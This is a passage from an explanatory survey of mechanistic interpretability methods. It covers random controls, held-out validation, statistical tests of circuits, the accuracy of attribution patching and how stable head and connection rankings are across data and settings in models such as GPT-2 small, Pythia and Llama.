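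Researchers must also decide what the random heads should have in common with the selected ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* draws some controls from the same layers as the selected heads, and others from heads in those layers that also pay a similar amount of attention to the image. One selected group beat all 20 controls matched on both layer and attention, but not all 20 matched on layer alone.

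Random controls can also include important components by accident. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a change in six layers explained why Tulu-3-8B became more susceptible to hints late in its training. The six layers failed a test set in advance, which required them to have more than twice the effect of the strongest random set. Some random sets included layer 17, which contains the head most responsible for passing on the hint, and these sets produced 63% to 74% of the difference between the two training stages. Gupta and colleagues then excluded that layer and drew 20 new sets, all of which produced less than 30%. Excluding the layer made the controls easier to beat, but the new comparison tested more clearly whether layers without a known role have the same effect.

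Another check is to run the search on a network with scrambled weights, where there should be no circuit to find. When Conmy and colleagues did this, keeping the top k components and replacing the rest with zeros still gave circuits that seemed to improve on this network. They took this as a sign that the top-k method is more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

### Checking the winners on new prompts

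The highest scores in a sweep tend to be overestimates, because they are at the top partly by chance. Suppose no head has any effect and each score has a standard error of 0.035. The highest of 144 scores would still average about 0.09, or 2.5% of the IOI logit difference, but that head's score would average zero on new prompts.

Wang used separate prompts for each stage: 192 to shortlist heads, 200 pairs to decide which heads support or suppress the answer, and 500 to test the two groups. The suppressing heads also lowered accuracy on the 500 test prompts, so their effect was not limited to the prompts used to select them. Gupta and colleagues also tested their top eight heads on new wrong answers, although for Llama they had already used 20% of these answers to select the heads.

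New prompts that closely resemble the old ones are an easy test. Gupta and colleagues used a harder one, leaving out one type of hint when they chose the heads. In the two models they tested this way, the heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the wrong answers caused by the omitted type. This is stronger evidence that different hints work through the same heads.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that held-out controls can distinguish a repeatable effect from arbitrary disruption, but that a head's apparent specificity to one task may fail to replicate. It also warns about measuring drops in accuracy near a floor. If a model already answers at chance level, ablating an essential head may cause no visible drop, and testing more prompts will not help.

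### Testing a whole circuit

Even if every head passes, the resulting circuit may include unnecessary parts or perform no better than a random one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these concerns into five statistical tests. They applied them to circuits for induction, IOI, the year task and Python documentation:

| Test | What a circuit must do | Circuits that pass |
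|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full model on about half the prompts and lose on the other half | None |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with performance unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as an irrelevant one | Induction, Python |
| Sufficiency | Match the model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits | All four, but against random circuits of different sizes |
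| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits of the same size | Induction, IOI, year task |

As a check, Shi and colleagues ran the first three tests on two circuits that other researchers had built into small transformers from known programs, and both circuits passed all three.

The minimality test replaces an arbitrary cut-off such as 1% with a measured one. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is irrelevant, and measure the effect of removing one of its connections. They repeat this thousands of times to find how large an effect an irrelevant connection can have. They then compare the effect of removing each real connection with this range, applying a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

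The IOI and year circuits failed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the year circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI study described links between classes of heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned each link into connections between every head in one class and every head in the other. Many of the 1,041 resulting connections may never have been part of the original claim, so the test result does not mean that a fifth of the IOI heads are unnecessary.

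Passing the first three tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each takes an ideal circuit as its null hypothesis. A small experiment may miss a flaw, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. In the last two tests, a circuit passes only if the data show that it meets the standard. To show at the 5% level that it beats 90% of random circuits, it must beat at least 96 out of 100.

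How hard it is to show sufficiency also depends on the size of the random circuits. The IOI and year circuits outperformed random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, while the other two outperformed random circuits with 30%. These results show that all four circuits are far from random selections, but they can't be used to rank the circuits by quality.

With replacement tokens, removing every connection in the model did less damage on the IOI and year tasks than removing only the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same reversal for heads. The reversal disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality, especially with replacement tokens.

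## How much the rankings change with data and settings

A list of heads can pass every significance test on one set of prompts and still change when a researcher starts again with other prompts or other settings. Researchers usually compare two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of members the lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is lower than the share of members in common. For two lists of equal length with an index of J,

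shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

An index of 0.56 therefore means that 72% of each list also appears in the other, and an index of 0.8 means 89%.

Most stability studies compare connections between components (edges) rather than heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 connections. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently, so a result about connections does not directly apply to a ranking of heads.

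### How much one score varies between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of corrupting each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They give the task as IOI in the text but as the year task in the main plot's caption. They also plot IOI separately in an appendix and mention both tasks in their limitations, so the finding appears to cover both.

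Scores with a standard deviation of half their mean can still give a usable average. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.5 / √100, or 5% of the mean. That is small enough to distinguish a score of 1 from 0.5, but not 0.100 from 0.098. Lists of selected candidates become unstable when many scores lie close to the cut-off, which is more likely with 32,491 candidates than with 144.

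With so many connections, researchers usually estimate the scores instead, which adds a second source of variation.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patching effects at once from gradients. To estimate noising scores, a researcher runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and then makes one backward pass on the clean prompt. The backward pass gives the slope of the metric with respect to every activation. If a is a head's output on the clean prompt, a′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇M(a) the slope of the metric at a, then

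estimated change = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The formula multiplies the change in each value of the head's activation by the matching slope and sums the results. Reversing the sign gives the estimated drop. Nanda describes the denoising version, which takes the slope on the corrupted prompt and moves the activation towards its clean value.

A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so each prompt pair takes about as much as four forward passes, however many heads the model has. Exact patching of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

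The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is 3a − a²/2, where a is that output. Patching lowers the metric from 4 to 0, so the exact drop is 4. The slope at a = 2 is only 1, so the estimated drop is 2. This can happen when the later layers are nearly saturated, so that reducing the signal slightly has little effect on the metric but removing it causes a large drop.

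Nanda expects the approximation to be decent for small activations, such as head outputs, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find promising components and then patching those exactly.

### A head that drops from 7th to 27th

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares estimated and exact scores for individual heads. Over 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest exact effect (0.765) but ranked 27th by estimated effect (0.174). A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by estimated effect, the number in the published circuit, would have missed it. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head, though Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous token head.

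Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a term for curvature. With δ = a′ − a,

corrected change = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the activation. In the invented example, the second derivative is −1 and δ is −2. The first term is −2 and the second is ½ × (−1) × (−2)² = −2, so the total is −4, which matches the exact drop. Software can compute the extra term without building the matrix, and the calculation takes nearly three times as long as the plain estimate.

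The correction leaves some error because the metric in a real model is not a simple quadratic. It raised head 4.11's score to 0.404, still only about half the exact value, and moved the head up to 12th. A correction that is large relative to the estimate also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. For 4.11, the ratio of correction to estimate was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 identified 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

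The benefit depends heavily on the model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact scores. The last column shows the error when the change from a to a′ is split into five smaller steps and each one is corrected.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
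| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On the factual prompts, where a random token replaced one word, even five steps left an error of nearly half the range. It is safer there to patch a shortlist of heads exactly than to correct the estimates.

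The correction also did little to improve the overall order of the heads. Zhang and Wang measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of head pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-2 small on IOI, τ was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it, so about 78% of pairs were in the right order both times, compared with 50% by chance. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the plain estimate had a τ of only 0.409, which means about 70% of pairs were in the right order.

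Most pairs consist of two heads with tiny effects, so these figures are less serious than they sound. In GPT-2 small, the 26 heads with the highest estimates included 25 of the 26 with the highest exact scores, missing only head 4.11. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.983 when computed on their sizes but only 0.60 when computed on their ranks, and the two top-20 lists shared 19 heads. Attribution patching is therefore much better for choosing a shortlist than for ordering the heads below it.

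### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues found that the estimates for single connections also varied more between prompts than the exact scores did, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. They then measured how this variation affects whole circuits, mainly using a version of the estimate that averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

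Their main test was a bootstrap. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on 100 such datasets, then ran similar tests with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, the year task and subject-verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The averages below are for circuits made of connections:

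| Source of the new data | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two random sets of 20 connections from GPT-2 small would almost never have a connection in common, so even 0.561 is far above chance. But the average includes a 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where nearly every setting Méloux and colleagues tried produced a circuit of just one connection. Without that case, the average for resampled prompts is 0.50. On IOI, the index was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version.

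In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. This is odd, because resampling old prompts should change the circuits less than generating new ones. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the underlying datasets probably differed in other ways. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is also a poor one, so its instability is weak evidence about how stable accurate circuits are.

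Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task with bootstrap results passes, and it has a perfect score. But the threshold is hard to apply to small circuits, because a single differing connection can be enough to fail. Two circuits of seven connections that share six have an index of 6/8, or 0.75. Two circuits of 100 connections can differ in ten and still pass, with an index of 90/110, or 0.82.

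A longer list can look much more stable. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* ranked GPT-2 small's connections on three subsets of IOI data. The top 1%, about 325 connections, differed by 3.9% between subsets (a Jaccard index of about 0.92), and the rankings had a correlation of 0.985. By comparison, the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small usually had about 20 connections.

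### Changing the settings

Adding signed scores across token positions can cancel real effects, as it can across prompts. Adding absolute values avoids this. In the same study of token positions, switching between the two methods changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, more than four times the difference between data subsets.

Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the gradient method, the replacement value and the way to combine scores over prompts, then compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the year task, the Jaccard index fell as low as 0.086, which corresponds to three shared connections between circuits of 10 and 28. On IOI it fell to 0.071, which corresponds to one shared connection between circuits of nine and six. The two year circuits performed almost equally well, with outputs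 that differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, so neither could be preferred on performance.

Two circuits of very different sizes can have a low index even if one contains the other. In the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced an IOI circuit of 448 connections, and its index with the typical seven-connection circuit was 0.016. This is 7/448, the value expected if the larger circuit contains all seven connections of the smaller one. Researchers who compare lists of different lengths should therefore also report how much of the shorter list is in the longer one.

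When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, so the searches consistently excluded most of the model as unimportant. But just four connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Three of these involved only MLPs, and the fourth ran from head 9.9 to the logits. None of the 50 most frequently selected connections involved heads 8.11, 7.10 or 6.9, which researchers had found for this task by both path patching and ordinary denoising.

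Corruption strength is another setting. Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. They recommend testing a range of strengths, since a circuit found at only one strength may depend on that choice.

### Does a better ranking make a better circuit?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether rankings are useful, not whether they are stable. It runs every method on the same tasks and models, cuts each ranking at nine sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, and measures how well each resulting circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB.

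One of its scores measures the average distance between the circuits and the full model. Zero is perfect, and a random ranking scores 0.75 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Attribution patching of connections scored 0.03 when the replacement values came from a changed prompt, but 0.29 when they were averages.

The benchmark's other score rewards rankings that put helpful components first, and it can exceed 1. The table compares four ways of ranking for IOI:

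| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same with slopes averaged between the two inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 | 0.30 |

In the Qwen model, the averaged estimate beat exact patching, which can happen because even exact scores for single connections miss interactions between them. The last row mostly reflects how the benchmark measures size. Including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections, so a circuit of whole heads reaches the size limit sooner. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, whole-component scores did better than connection scores, reaching 1.69 compared with 1.00.

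One team in the competition tried to improve its circuits by resampling the data and discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Together with two other changes to the selection step, this raised the IOI score from 2.08 to 2.39 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 3.20 to 3.01 in Gemma 2-2B. The gains were modest, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the resampling.

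### Ties among 1,024 heads

Heads can also look stable for a trivial reason. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with eight layers of 128 heads (1,024 in total) to choose the next step in simple proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model, they extracted circuits, counted how many of the connections that route information belonged to each head, and listed the ten heads with the highest counts.

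The two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, equivalent to sharing about eight of ten heads. But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by their order in its list, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the index fell to 0.028 without any change to the circuits or scores. A separate scoring method, which produced no ties at the cut-off, gave an index of 0.006, about what two random lists would give.

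The low overlap does not show that the two models solve proofs differently, since training can give a particular job to any of the heads in a layer. It is, however, a reason to state how ties were handled when publishing a top ten. Exact ties are less likely with noising scores, which are averages of continuous measurements, but heads with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks when the prompts change.

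Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model and found an index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, close to the minimum that Méloux and colleagues propose. But for the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random lists of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap of 0.8 can therefore mean a lot or almost nothing, depending on how many candidates there are.

### Families of prompts

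Some variation between prompts reflects real differences in what the model does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, using the signals that pass between components instead of patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two clear groups, depending on whether the subject or the indirect object comes first in the opening clause. The template makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the wording.

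*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* finds roughly the same division by name order in GPT-2 small, although passive sentences are scattered across its groups. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness scores when the subject came first, which also fits this division.

If a dataset mixes both orders, a head's average score depends on the proportion of each. A head that scores 0.6 on one order and 0 on the other will average 0.3 in a balanced dataset and 0.36 if 60% of the prompts have the first order. Adding more prompts makes this average more precise but doesn't show that the head scores differently on the two orders. Researchers can see this difference by ranking the heads separately for each order.

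Head 9.9 plays the same role in both groups of GPT-2 small's circuits but responds to different incoming signals in each. A list of heads would therefore include it for both orders without showing this difference in how the model reaches its answer. A list of connections could show it.

### Different connections, the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite case, in which the connections changed but the computation apparently did not. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model must repeat the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and added a control set with a natural mix of common and rare words. They made three independent datasets for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with each dataset, which gave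 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency, because those from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands:

| Model | Mean Jaccard index, same band | Mean Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gaps are statistically reliable but small. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band differ almost as much as two circuits for different bands, so most of the variation comes from repeating the search with new prompts.

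To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the added connections came from, depending on the model. This suggests that connections found only with rare words, for example, are not specialised for them. Adding the same number of random connections helped very little. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

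Whole circuits also worked on one another's inputs, though not equally well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained more of the other circuits' connections, which probably explains the difference.

These tests could have missed real specialisation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried them where they expected to find it. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two behaviours used different components, the tests detected differences in both the connections and the computation. This makes the negative result on word frequency more convincing, although that result applies to connections averaged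 over token positions and could miss finer specialisation.

The circuits found also depend on the search method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used gradient estimates instead of ACDC, the index between the new and old circuits was only 0.28 to 0.60. In models larger than Pythia-160M, circuits selected by the averaged-slope estimate recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. The estimates rank connections one at a time, so the highest-ranked ones may not form a working path. Méloux and colleagues also used this kind of estimate, so some of the instability they measured may have the same cause.

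Results also depend on which connections the test keeps. A strict test keeps only the selected connections, while a looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component, such as a head, that has at least one selected connection. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. A test that keeps whole heads is similarly lenient, so its results aren't comparable to faithfulness scores for connections.

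### The heads and algorithms that recur

The strongest IOI heads in GPT-2 small have reappeared in several independent experiments. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) changed the names in the prompt, then restored each head's clean output at the last position. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 helped most, the same name movers that Wang and colleagues found by path patching and Zhang and Nanda found by denoising. Head 10.7 was again strongly negative. Restoring 9.9 alone recovered 102% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and 96% after Munigety reworded the prompts.

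These results agree partly because all three experiments removed the correct name from the corrupted prompt, which makes name movers easy to find. In the noising sweep by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, head 9.9 ranked only twelfth. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks its versions of six search algorithms by comparing their top heads with the published ones. If developers adjust their methods until they recover those heads, later agreement is no longer independent evidence.

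Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and found that performance stayed steady even when individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which helped continue sequences such as the days of the week, weakened late in training just as head 11.0 began to perform the same function.

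Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the IOI circuit at each checkpoint to check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step, they used path patching to compare the effect of the expected heads with the effect of everything that could influence that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect. Their share stayed above 70% for the final step, which promotes the right name and suppresses the wrong one. The shares did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. The results were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest had no duplicate token heads.

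The set of heads and MLPs in each circuit also tended to change less over training in larger models. But Méloux and colleagues found that the connections were less stable in larger models under resampling, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same when they repeated their searches. These results are compatible, because a large model can keep using many of the same components while having more interchangeable connections between them.

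The list of top-ranked heads can change while the mechanism stays the same, and the reverse can also happen. A direct test is to keep the heads found with one dataset, replace the outputs of all the others, and measure performance on a second dataset, then swap the datasets and repeat. If both lists work about equally well on both datasets, the lists probably differ because of redundant heads or borderline scores. If each list works only on the dataset it came from, the model may be using different mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues caution that their evidence comes from simple tasks in one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.
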